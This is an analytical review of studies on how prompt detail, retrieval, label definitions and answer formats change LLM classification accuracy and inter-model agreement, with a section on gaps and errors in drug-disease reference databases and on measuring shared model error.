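A more detailed prompt tends to raise accuracy when it supplies information the model needs and lacks, such as where the boundary between two categories lies in the answer key. Definitions of familiar terms can lower accuracy, and a required answer format can raise or lower it. Most of the experiments behind these conclusions measured only accuracy. Apart from the drug experiment, only two also measured whether agreement between the models increased.

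### Instructions written for human annotators

Researchers who hire people to classify texts give them a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to handle borderline cases. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three codebooks from experimental economics as prompts. One is for deciding whether a chat message makes a promise or is empty talk. The other two are for judging how many steps of strategic reasoning a message shows. Roughly, a level-0 player ignores what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

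The minimal prompt described the categories in one line. The full prompt reproduced the codebook's definitions and background, but not its worked examples. The table gives each model's accuracy under the minimal prompt, then under the full one.

| Model | Promises (1,494 items) | Strategy in a voting game (493) | Strategy in coordination games (851) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2% → 74.2% | 47.4% → 81.3% | 49.6% → 81.0% |
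| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9% → 64.3% | 52.5% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 68.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 63.3% | 53.1% → 70.8% | 38.8% → 64.4% |

The codebooks raised accuracy by 16 to 34 percentage points on the strategy tasks and hardly changed it on promises. Çelebi and Penczynski argue that models can already recognize a promise, whereas "level 2" is a technical term that the prompt has to define. Their explanation is incomplete, because adding the codebook's 21 worked examples to the full prompt raised accuracy on promises by 8 to 21 points. The examples apparently helped by showing which borderline messages the annotators had counted as promises.

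Making the codebooks 50% to 275% longer did not significantly change the accuracy of GPT 5.4, the strongest model, whether the added text was relevant explanation or irrelevant material. The smaller models were easier to overload, and in the voting game they did best with full category definitions and little or no background. Extra reasoning did not make up for missing definitions, and with the minimal prompt it lowered GPT 5.4's accuracy in the voting game by 11.5 points.

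This study measured accuracy only on items where two human annotators had agreed, and those annotators had worked from the same codebooks. The full prompt therefore gave the models the rules behind the answer key. None of the prompts in the drug experiment did this, since none defined what counted as a treatment in the reference graph.

The accuracies also limit how much two models can disagree. Their agreement must be at least the sum of their accuracies minus 100%, so GPT 5.4 and Qwen 397B must have agreed on at least 64% of the voting-game messages under the full prompt. Under the minimal prompt, their accuracies are compatible with any agreement from 0% to 97%. Agreement probably rose with the full prompt, and anyone could check this using the researchers' published data.

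Adding detail to a prompt raises accuracy only if whoever writes the detail knows the right answers. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models from different companies labelled what tutors were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, choosing among 29 kinds of tutoring move and "none". Two education experts supplied the answer key of 4,032 labels. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol revise the experts' early codebook with different amounts of expert help.

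| Source of the added detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (early codebook) | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with experts editing some of its revisions | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, using experts' answers to questions about the rules | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, using 120 cases that experts labelled and explained | 64.9% |
| The experts themselves, over six months | 57.8% |

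When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone, it had access to the cases the six models disagreed about, but not to how the experts would label them. It rewrote all the entries, and accuracy stayed the same. The experts' labels and reasons supplied the missing decisions. The comparison with the six-month codebook is less impressive than it looks, though, because the same two experts had produced the answer key and finished their six months of work before they explained the 120 cases. Each expert spent three hours on the explanations, but the knowledge in them had taken much longer to acquire.

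A clearer codebook can also change the human labels that models are scored against. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models with three human coders on 14 classification tasks from political science. For one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, they wrote a second codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The humans' agreement with each other rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse.

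The human coders had relabelled the same 100 texts with the new codebook, so the models' better scores may partly reflect more consistent reference labels. The three coders had also written the paper and developed the new codebook, so they may have shared an understanding of it that isn't written in the codebook itself.

### Reference material added to each question

Other researchers use retrieval, in which a program looks up material for each question and adds it to the prompt. Gupta, Surolia and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health*, tested it on messages to Wysa, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs all five authors. Six models each sorted 1,680 messages into categories such as "panic attack", "trauma" and "no risk", once unaided and once with material retrieved from a separate set of messages that clinicians had labelled.

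Retrieval raised GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy from 48.3% to 72.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini gained 4 to 8 points, while GPT-5 mini (up 1.6 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (down 1.0) did not change significantly. Retrieval also raised agreement between models. GPT-4.1 nano matched Claude Sonnet 4 on 60.6% of messages without retrieval and 75.1% with it, and its agreement with GPT-5 mini rose from 49.0% to 73.0%.

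Greater accuracy in the other two models can explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to show a small version of the trade-off. With retrieval, its agreement with o4-mini rose from 71.8% to 74.9%, and with Claude from 77.1% to 78.4%, although its own accuracy did not improve. The other two models became more accurate, so they gave more of the right answers that Gemini was already giving. If the errors of Gemini and o4-mini were independent, both would have been right on 55.7% of messages without retrieval and 60.9% with it. That gain of about five points is larger than the 3.1-point rise in their agreement, so the rise can be explained without assuming that the models came to share more errors.

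Accuracy can also stay steady while the kind of mistake changes. With retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 86% of panic attacks, up from 56% without it, but correctly identified only 75% of the harmless messages as harmless, down from 90%. This may well be an improvement for a service that sends flagged users to a helpline.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to measure both accuracy and agreement. It tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. In one condition, the models saw only the question and its options. In the other, they also saw a report on the question and its options, which a separate program had compiled from a curated radiology knowledge base. Every model received the same report for a given question.

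| Measure | Question only | With report |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a model | 74% | 81% |
| Share of models giving the most common answer (median question) | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most common answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions on which at least 80% of models agreed but fewer than 40% were right | 1 | 3 |

The report helped 30 of the 34 models. Weak models gained the most. LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, one of the smallest, rose from 56% to 76%. Only DeepSeek-R1, Palmyra-X5 and Qwen3-235B got worse, and they had been the three most accurate models without the report. None of these drops is statistically significant, and top scorers often score lower on a second test. Still, we would expect this pattern if the report mainly supplied facts that the stronger models already had.

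The average model improved, but the panel's majority vote got four more questions wrong. This could easily be chance. Even if the majority had switched from right to wrong on exactly four questions and never the other way, a sign test would give p = 0.125. The counts may also be unreliable. In the same table, the median share of models that chose the wrong majority answer is 15% for one of the two question sets, which is possible only if those questions had at least seven options.

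Such a gap would not be surprising, however, because the weaker models' mistakes without the report were scattered over several options. A vote already removed most of them, which left few for the report to correct. The report could still lead many models to the same wrong answer. In the worst cases, 27 fewer of the 34 models answered correctly.

Agreement rose on 106 questions, and the majority was wrong on 11 of these (10%). On the other 63 questions, where agreement fell or stayed the same, the majority was wrong on nine (14%), assuming both counts refer to the majority with the report. A rise in agreement on a question was therefore very weak evidence that the majority was right.

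### Definitions of terms the model already knows

*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) compares how well four models, all now obsolete (GPT-4, LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B), classified texts with and without expert definitions of the labels. In one dataset, e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other three are more specialised: WellXplain involves sorting posts by the aspect of wellbeing they concern, HateXplain covers hate speech, and WiCE involves judging whether evidence supports a claim. The researchers scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The table gives the score without definitions, then with them.

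| Model | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.33 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.47 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Phi-3 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.03 → 0.05 |

Adding definitions to the prompt lowered every model's score on e-SNLI. On the specialised datasets, it raised nine of the 12 scores, but several of the gains were tiny, and LLaMA-3 lost almost half its score on WellXplain.

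Another experiment suggests why the general task was different. The researchers attached the definitions to the wrong labels, for example by giving "neutral" the definition of "contradiction". A classifier that followed these definitions perfectly would have averaged about −0.2 on three equally common labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.74 on e-SNLI, down from 0.83 with the correct definitions. It evidently relied on the label names, which it knew from training. On WellXplain, the same swap halved its score, from 0.35 to 0.17.

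This explains why the definitions did not help on e-SNLI, but not why they lowered accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that the definitions interfered with what the models had already learned. Another possibility, which they did not test, is that the definitions were stricter than the standard the annotators used. The expert definition of "entailment" requires that the second sentence *necessarily* follow from the first, and people who label everyday sentences may accept less. A model that followed the definition would then be marked wrong wherever its stricter answer differed from the annotators' label.

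The researchers also had each model write its own definitions from labelled training examples similar to the text being labelled. These definitions raised all four models' scores on WellXplain, to between 0.42 and 0.55, but on e-SNLI every model still did better with no definitions. As with the tutoring transcripts, detail drawn from labelled cases could help where the model could not already apply the labels as people did.

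### Constraints on the form of the answer

A required format can change accuracy a great deal, even though it adds no facts about the question. In *Influence of structured output constraints*, Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026) gave five models 100 scan request forms that a radiologist had written in the style of real ones. The models had to choose the scan type, body part, use of contrast agent and urgency, once in free text and once in JSON with a fixed list of choices for each item. The table gives the share of forms on which a model got all four items right.

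| Model | Free text | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 76% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 41% |
| medgemma-27b | 31% | 34% |

Only GPT-5-Thinking's fall is clearly larger than chance. Gemini's confidence intervals overlap (43% to 63% in free text and 56% to 75% with structure), so its gain does not meet the study's criterion for a relevant difference.

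The two columns are also not quite comparable, because radiologists judged every free-text answer by hand. For the structured answers, a program first compared each item with the reference, and the radiologists then decided whether the mismatches were acceptable, except on urgency, where any mismatch counted as an error. GPT-5-Thinking's urgency score hardly changed (80% to 82%), but its score for the part of the body fell from 100% to 85% and its score for contrast from 95% to 78%. It therefore declined only on items where the radiologists could be lenient, and they may have been more lenient with free text than with structured answers. But Gemini improved on those same items, so scoring alone probably does not explain both results.

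The structured condition added two kinds of detail at once, a JSON format and a closed list of options that included 31 parts of the body. If the list was the problem, a longer one might fix it while keeping JSON. Bahaaeldin and colleagues suggest letting the model answer freely and then converting the answer to the structured format with a second prompt, but they did not test this.

### When added knowledge lowers agreement

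Agreement between models rose with added detail in all the experiments so far that measured it. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) report the opposite in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade texts written by other models. Normally, the judges scored each text against a shared checklist. Under a procedure called MERG, each judge instead recalled relevant expert knowledge, listed its own likely biases, and then wrote its own grading criteria. The average correlation between the judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by Qwen3-235B.

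Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement was largely an illusion, because all three judges rewarded fluent, well-formatted writing, and that the added knowledge made the grading "more substantive". But MERG also removed the shared checklist, and judges who use different criteria will disagree more with or without added knowledge. The paper's follow-up tests separate the two changes.

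| Grading procedure | Correlation, DeepSeek-R1 texts | Correlation, Qwen3-235B texts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checklist, no added knowledge | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Added knowledge, each judge's own criteria (main test) | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Added knowledge, each judge's own criteria (follow-up) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Each judge's own criteria under five shared headings | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude's knowledge-based criteria, shared by all (Gemini and GPT only) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

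In the last row, the judges had criteria that drew on expert knowledge and agreed almost as much as they did with the ordinary checklist. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the separate criteria and not from the knowledge. (The second and third rows appear to describe the same procedure, and the paper does not explain why their results differ so much.)

With MERG, agreement rose for educational texts (by 0.22) and academic texts (by 0.27) and fell slightly for literature. The researchers cite this against the objection that MERG merely added noise, which would have lowered agreement everywhere. But the same pattern could arise if each judge wrote its own criteria, because judges are likely to write similar criteria for an academic abstract and different ones for a horror story.

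The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the grades became more accurate, since they had no human ratings. Their best evidence is a model-written pitch for a company offering private tutoring to Chinese schoolchildren, a business that China banned in 2021. With the checklist, Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3. Under MERG, Claude cut its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, both citing the ban, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges disagreed more here because some of them had noticed a fatal flaw. The example is convincing, but the researchers found it among the texts on which the judges disagreed most, so it is weak evidence about the typical text.

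They also trained two reward models, one on the grades from each procedure, to score another model's answers during training. Training against the reward model built on ordinary grades improved quality for 400 steps before it declined, while training against the one built on MERG grades improved it for 1,200. The longer improvement would be real evidence of better grading if the measure of quality were sound, but the main text does not explain how they measured quality without human ratings. They call the experiment preliminary.

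### Agreement and accuracy together

Three studies measured both accuracy and agreement between models as the prompt became more detailed. The table lists Farajiamiri et al. twice because the accuracy of the average model and that of the majority vote moved in opposite directions.

| | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models rose | Gupta and colleagues: labelled messages (most models)<br>Farajiamiri and colleagues: reference report (average model) | Yao and colleagues: narrower scope, disease name and JSON format<br>Farajiamiri and colleagues: reference report (majority vote, by four questions) |
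| Agreement between models fell | No study | No study |

The two studies in the top left cell added information directly relevant to the answer. The longer prompts in the drug experiment added no facts about drugs, so the models had to come up with the treatments themselves. This difference fits the pattern in the single-measure studies, but the three experiments also differ in many other ways. In particular, the radiology and mental-health questions each had one right answer, so a model could not lose points by giving a shorter list.

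The drug experiment's place in the table also depends on the choice of measure. It belongs on the right if judged by Dice scores and recall. Its success rate was highest under the most detailed prompt, so it would move to the left by that measure. The trade-off cell would then contain only a difference of four questions, which may be due to chance.

Studies of codebooks, label definitions and answer formats report accuracy but no matching figures for agreement. Kohli's test of step-by-step reasoning comes close to supplying both, but its instruction did not specify anything more about the question. The bottom row of the table is empty mainly because the data are missing. The pitch for the tutoring company suggests that row's left cell might contain cases where a prompt adds knowledge that some models use and others ignore, so that accuracy rises and agreement falls. All three studies in the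 table come from medicine or mental health, and nobody has yet filled in the same table for another field.

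## When models and the knowledge base disagree, which one is wrong?

For drugs and diseases, an answer missing from the reference isn't necessarily the model's mistake, because curated sources leave out many accepted treatments and record others under codes that don't match. Experts have to examine the disagreements to find out which side is wrong.

### Three ways to miss the reference

The model's answer may be false. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) point out in *LABEL* that ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis. A model that lists it as a treatment for that disease has made a dangerous mistake.

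The model's answer may instead be true but missing from the knowledge base. US regulators approved amitriptyline for depression, but doctors also prescribe it for nerve pain, so a knowledge base built only from US drug labels would not link the drug to nerve pain. DeLuca, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)*, report that such off-label prescriptions account for up to 20% to 32% of all US prescriptions.

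The answer may also be true but given at another level of description or under the wrong code. Nimodipine limits brain damage after bleeding from a burst aneurysm. Moodley and colleagues found that DrugCentral recorded this use as "subarachnoid hemorrhage", while LabeledIn, another database, recorded it as "berry aneurysm". Each term captures part of the same approved use, but a program that compares codes finds no match. A model that answers "metformin, A10BA03" for type II diabetes has named the right drug but given the code for buformin, a related drug.

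The reference can also contain errors. DrugCentral listed digitalis poisoning as a use of digoxin, although an overdose of digoxin causes it. A model that correctly left digoxin out would have lower recall.

### What a missing link means

In a closed-world reading, anything absent from the reference counts as false. This suits an airline's timetable, since a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist. In an open-world reading, anything absent counts as unknown, which suits most drug databases better.

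The choice can change precision a great deal. Suppose a model gives $N$ answers, of which the reference supports $s$, contradicts $r$ and does not cover $u$. If a share $q$ of the uncovered answers is true, and the reference is right about the others, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{s + qu}{N}$$

The closed-world reading sets $q$ to 0. The open-world reading leaves $q$ unknown, so precision could be anything from $s/N$ to $(s+u)/N$. Some evaluators drop the uncovered answers and report $s/(s+r)$, which assumes that uncovered answers are true as often as covered ones. If a model lists four supported drugs, one contradicted and five uncovered, precision is 40% under the closed-world reading, between 40% and 90% under the open-world reading, and 80% if the evaluator drops the uncovered drugs.

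A list of treatments cannot be used to show that a model's answer is wrong unless the list also has negative entries. MeDIC, the database that DeLuca and colleagues built, includes contraindications for this purpose and treats all unlisted drug-disease pairs as possible new uses. But a contraindication is an imperfect negative, because a drug can be approved for a disease and still be unsafe for some patients who have it.

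The database repoDB also includes drug-disease pairs in which the drug failed. *A standard database for drug repositioning* reports 6,677 approved pairs and 4,123 failed ones. Yao and colleagues took 13,558 treatment links from repoDB, more than both groups combined, so they probably used a later version or counted differently. They do not say whether they removed the failed pairs. If they didn't, their reference lists as treatments some drugs that failed in trials.

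### Correct additions lower the score

Yao and colleagues hoped that models would fill real gaps in the graph, but Dice and Jaccard scores penalise any addition, even a correct one. Suppose the reference lists 12 drugs and a model gives 10, of which 8 are in the reference. Its Dice score is 16/22 = 0.73. A second model that gives the same 10 plus 4 real treatments missing from the reference scores only 16/26 = 0.62.

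However, gaps in the graph probably explain little of the very low scores under prompt C, because list length affects those scores far more. For example, if a model names five drugs and two of them are in a 150-code reference, its Dice score is 4/155 = 0.026. If experts confirm the other three and add them to the reference, the score rises only to 10/158 = 0.063.

### Curated sources disagree with each other

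A model cannot match two references that differ. *Toward a comprehensive drug ontology* (Sharp, 2017) combined drug uses from 12 sources and translated them into common terms. Each pair of a drug and a use appeared in an average of only 1.14 sources, so at least 85% of pairs appeared in just one. This overstates the disagreement about treatments, because the largest source also lists chemicals that cause disease. But even the pairs in DrugBank appeared in an average of only 1.70 sources, so at least 29% of them appeared nowhere else.

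Moodley and colleagues provide a more direct comparison between their own list of approved drug uses and LabeledIn. Human annotators compiled both lists, and for 11 drugs both teams read the same label. For those drugs, the published counts add up to 62 uses for Moodley's team and 39 for LabeledIn, with 15 in common. The resulting Dice score of 0.30 is about the same as that of the best-matched pair of models under prompt A in the drug experiment. DrugCentral's agreement with the two lists was similarly low (0.29 and 0.35). For seven of the 11 drugs, no use appeared in all three sources.

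A model that reproduced one team's list perfectly would therefore score only 0.30 against the other's. The limit on Jaccard similarity derived earlier means that no list could have an average similarity above 0.59 to both. Eleven drugs is a small sample, and methotrexate accounts for about half of the shared uses, but both teams were people reading identical documents.

Many of the mismatches were differences in wording. Moodley and colleagues ran a larger comparison between DrugCentral and their own list, and asked two medical experts which differently coded entries meant the same thing, such as "hyperaldosteronism" and "Conn's syndrome". Counting these entries as matches nearly halved the number of unmatched DrugCentral uses, but roughly 40% of all DrugCentral uses still had no match. Some of the unmatched uses were probably correct, because Moodley's annotators read only one label per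 drug. Tretinoin, for instance, treats acne in some products and leukaemia in others.

Merging databases does not necessarily solve the problem. PrimeKG also takes its links between drugs and diseases from DrugCentral, according to Rayeed and colleagues, so three of the four sources behind the drug experiment's graph have heavily overlapping origins. Rayeed and colleagues searched official US labels for 1,416 of PrimeKG's approved uses and found the disease named for only 24% of them. Their program looked for the exact disease or a synonym, while PrimeKG often records a narrow subtype, so much of this gap is probably a difference in how specifically the disease is named.

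The choice of level can also change the size of a reference. DeLuca and colleagues list 11,068 approved uses, but their software expands the list to 302,000 by extending each use to every subtype of the disease. A model that reproduced the original list exactly would have a recall of 3.7% against the extended one. They warn that the added links are not approved uses and that some are likely to be false. For example, extending "diabetes" to its subtypes would make metformin a standard treatment for type I.

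A system's score can change with the reference even when the system stays the same. In *Strategies for robust, accurate, and generalizable benchmarking of drug discovery platforms*, a program that predicts drug uses had a top-ten accuracy of 6.8% against one database and 11.3% against another. On the 191 diseases in both databases, its accuracy was 6.5% against the first and 9.3% against the second.

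### The right drug or disease under the wrong code

Models often know a medical term without knowing its code. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital notes with the relevant phrases already marked. The models had to give each phrase's code in SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms. Between 14% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the current US edition, and only 30% to 45% matched the answer key. The researchers' company sells competing software and used it to produce much of the key, which biases the accuracy figures against the models but does not affect the count of non-existent codes.

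Some of the wrong codes still expressed the right idea. For a measure of red blood cell size, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a correct code from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests, instead of one from SNOMED CT.

Older studies show how often a model picks the right family of codes but the wrong exact code. In *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes*, GPT-4 converted Canadian diagnosis codes to ICD-9-CM, the system used in the drug experiment. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* tested models fine-tuned to code clinical notes. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (Chen, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) had models find the ATC codes of Canadian drug products by choosing from a menu at each level.

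| Study | Task | Exact code | Right family |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes* | ICD-9-CM, GPT-4 | 48.6% | 84.3% (first three digits) |
| *Enhancing medical coding efficiency* | ICD-10, specially trained models | 69.2% | 87.2% (category) |
| Chen and colleagues | ATC, GPT-4o, menu with names | 78.4% | 84.3% (level 3) |
| Chen and colleagues | ATC, Llama 3.1 70B, menu with names | 60.3% | 74.6% (level 3) |
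| Chen and colleagues | ATC, Llama 3.1 70B, menu of codes only | 40.0% | 68.7% (level 3) |

The last two rows isolate Llama's knowledge of the codes, because it saw the same drug products both times. When the menu left out the names, Llama lost a third of its exact matches. GPT-4o was also one of the models in the drug experiment, where it had no menu and may have made more coding errors.

Identifiers are hard for models because most of them are arbitrary codes. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) explains that a model can only memorise such codes. It cites a result in which GPT-4o gave the right identifier for 8% of the terms in a vocabulary of disease signs. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) found that the best predictor of success was how familiar the identifier was likely to be.

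However, coding errors probably do not explain the low scores under prompt C. If two models name the same drugs, and each gives the right code with probability $c$ and otherwise a code the other doesn't give, their expected Dice score is $c^2$. To reach 0.85, they would each have to code about 92% of the drugs correctly. Coding errors could explain the low scores only if the models made the same mistakes, or if Yao and colleagues compared the models with each other by drug name but with the reference by code. Under prompts A and B, where agreement was much lower, coding errors could have had a large effect.

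An evaluator can prevent most invented codes by giving the model a list of real codes to choose from. *Large language models as medical code selectors* reports almost no invented codes for most of the 33 models that received search results with the question. But the model can still choose the wrong code from the list. When Born and colleagues supplied five candidates per phrase, invented codes practically disappeared, but F1 fell from 44–61% to 19–23%.

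### When the reference covers less

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, separate claims that a reference does not cover from claims that it contradicts. They had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and moving on to subjects mentioned in earlier articles. After 120,000 articles per model, only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three collections.

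A fourth model then compared claims from each article with Wikipedia and labelled them supported, refuted, or insufficient if Wikipedia had too little information to tell. The verified share is the fraction of all claims labelled supported ($s/N$), and precision is that fraction after excluding insufficient claims ($s/(s+r)$). The table compares samples of 1,000 subjects that all three models wrote about against samples from outside that group.

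| Model | Verified share, shared subjects | Verified share, other subjects | Precision, shared subjects | Precision, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 78.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.1% | 64.5% | 95.2% | 94.1% |

Outside the shared subjects, the verified share fell by 8 to 15 points, while precision fell by about one point at most. Wikipedia had articles on 94% of the shared subjects but only 71% to 72% of the others. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the models' claims remained accurate but that there was less evidence to check them against.

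That conclusion is plausible, but it goes further than the data support. The figures include only subjects with a Wikipedia article, so missing articles did not directly lower them. The articles on obscure subjects were probably shorter, and a short article rarely contradicts an invented detail. Precision would then stay high even if the models were making more things up. In a random sample from a larger run of GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and did neither for 30.5%, so the share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 68.4% to 98.9%.

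The results also suggest that a subject's fame alone can raise both agreement between models and agreement with a reference. All three models write about well-known subjects, and Wikipedia covers those subjects best.

### When the reference has no gaps

When a reference is computed from the same data the model sees, gaps in the reference can't explain their disagreement. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models statistics on gene activity and asked them to select genes by stated rules. A standard statistical program, DESeq2, had produced the statistics, so applying the rules to them gave the correct list. Each model answered every prompt ten times. The table shows the Jaccard similarity between the models' lists and the correct one.

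| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genes below a strict error threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All genes in a borderline range | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the top-20 task, each model repeated its own list exactly in all ten runs, yet two of the three lists were mostly or entirely wrong. Missing reference entries cannot explain this, so a model's stable answers can be errors. The study used only one dataset, though, and Claude may have scored zero because it never properly read the input. In another task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

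Riasat measured each model's agreement with itself, but some of the agreement between models can be inferred from their scores. On the strict task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both matched the correct list exactly, so they also matched each other. On the top-20 task, Gemini's list was the correct list, so GPT-5.2's similarity to Gemini was 0.14, the same as its similarity to the correct list. In these two cases, the models agreed only when both were right, so the study gives no example of them sharing an error.

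### Asking experts who do not know the source

A fair test starts with a random sample of disagreements. The evaluator rewrites each one in the same plain form, such as "amitriptyline treats nerve pain", and hides whether it came from a model or from the reference. At least two experts judge every statement independently, using a written definition of "treats" and a separate label for statements that are true only of a broader or narrower disease. The statements should use names rather than codes, which a program can check separately. Including some answers that the model and the reference share also helps, since both could be wrong.

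The evaluator then reports what share of model-only answers and what share of reference-only links are false. The first share also gives a better estimate of precision. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 40 of them in the reference, and experts check a sample of 30 of the other 60 and find 18 true. If the 40 are all correct, estimated precision is 40% + 0.6 × 60% = 76%, compared with 40% under the closed-world reading. With a sample this small, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 85%.

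Existing studies do parts of this. Rayeed and colleagues had four annotators judge what 160 sentences stated about a drug and a disease, without seeing the graph's answer. The annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but annotators would probably agree less on whether a drug actually treats a disease. Moodley and colleagues gave each disputed pair to only one expert, so they could not measure agreement between experts. In Saeed and Razniewski's check, the human annotator saw the judging model's label before accepting or correcting it, which may have encouraged acceptance.

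For the drug experiment, the evaluator would need to sample the two kinds of disagreement separately. If a model names five drugs and two are in a 150-code reference, three drugs appear only in the model's answer and 148 codes appear only in the reference. A simple random sample of 100 such disagreements would contain about two of the model's answers, too few to estimate how often the model was wrong.

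## How can an evaluator with reference answers tell shared error from shared knowledge?

An evaluator with reference answers can count how often two models agree on the right answer and how often they agree on the same wrong one. Comparing these counts under two prompts shows how much of a rise in agreement comes from right answers and how much from wrong ones, which can't be determined from the agreement rate or the models' accuracy alone.

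### An example with 100 questions

Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, first under a short prompt and then under a detailed one.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model gets right | 55 | 60 |
| Questions on which the models agree | 40 | 80 |
| They agree and are right | 34 | 52 |
| They agree and are wrong | 6 | 28 |
| Reliability of an agreed answer | 34/40 = 85% | 52/80 = 65% |

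The detailed prompt makes each model slightly more accurate, and the number of questions both get right rises from 34 to 52. But shared wrong answers rise faster, from 6 to 28, so the share of agreed answers that are correct falls from 85% to 65%.

The better prompt depends on how the evaluator uses the answers. The detailed prompt is better for someone who relies on a single model. But if someone accepts only agreed answers, switching to it would add 18 right answers and 22 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if the benefit of a right answer is at least 1.2 times the harm of a wrong one, which is doubtful for drug treatments.

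Disagreement between the models also reveals a smaller share of the first model's errors under the detailed prompt. The second model disagrees with 39 of the first model's 45 errors (87%) under the short prompt, but with only 12 of 40 (30%) under the detailed prompt.

Gorbett and colleagues define the risk of false agreement as the share of jointly accepted claims that are false. It is 15% under the short prompt and 35% under the detailed one. Both figures are realistic, since they found typical values of 8% to 37% for models' written answers on three datasets.

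### What other measures show about the example

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much of the agreement between models reflects shared error rather than shared knowledge. The table applies three of them to the example, including two versions of the first.

| Measure | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Signed alignment | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Signed alignment, counting only identical wrong answers | 0.28 | 0.24 |
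| Chance-adjusted similarity | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| How well agreement predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.74 | 0.58 |

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) introduced signed alignment in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 models each of 3,000 factual questions twice, once on its own and once within a request for five related facts. For each question, a model scored +1 if both answers were right, −1 if both were wrong and 0 if only one was right. For almost every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time. But every model's average score was negative (−0.01 to −0.51), which means its answers were both wrong more often than both right.

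An evaluator can apply the same score to two models, but it says nothing about their agreement. Let $R$ be the share of questions that both get right, $W$ the share that both get wrong and $M$ the share that only one gets right. These add up to 1, and the two accuracies add up to $2R + M$, so

$$\text{Signed alignment} = R - W = (2R + M) - 1 = \text{Accuracy}_1 + \text{Accuracy}_2 - 1$$

The score rises in the example because each model's accuracy rises from 55% to 60%. Likewise, the negative scores in the study mean only that the models' average accuracy across the two formats was below 50%. The score is more useful if it assigns −1 only when the models give the same wrong answer. With that change, the example's score falls from 0.28 to 0.24, because shared errors increase by more than shared right answers.

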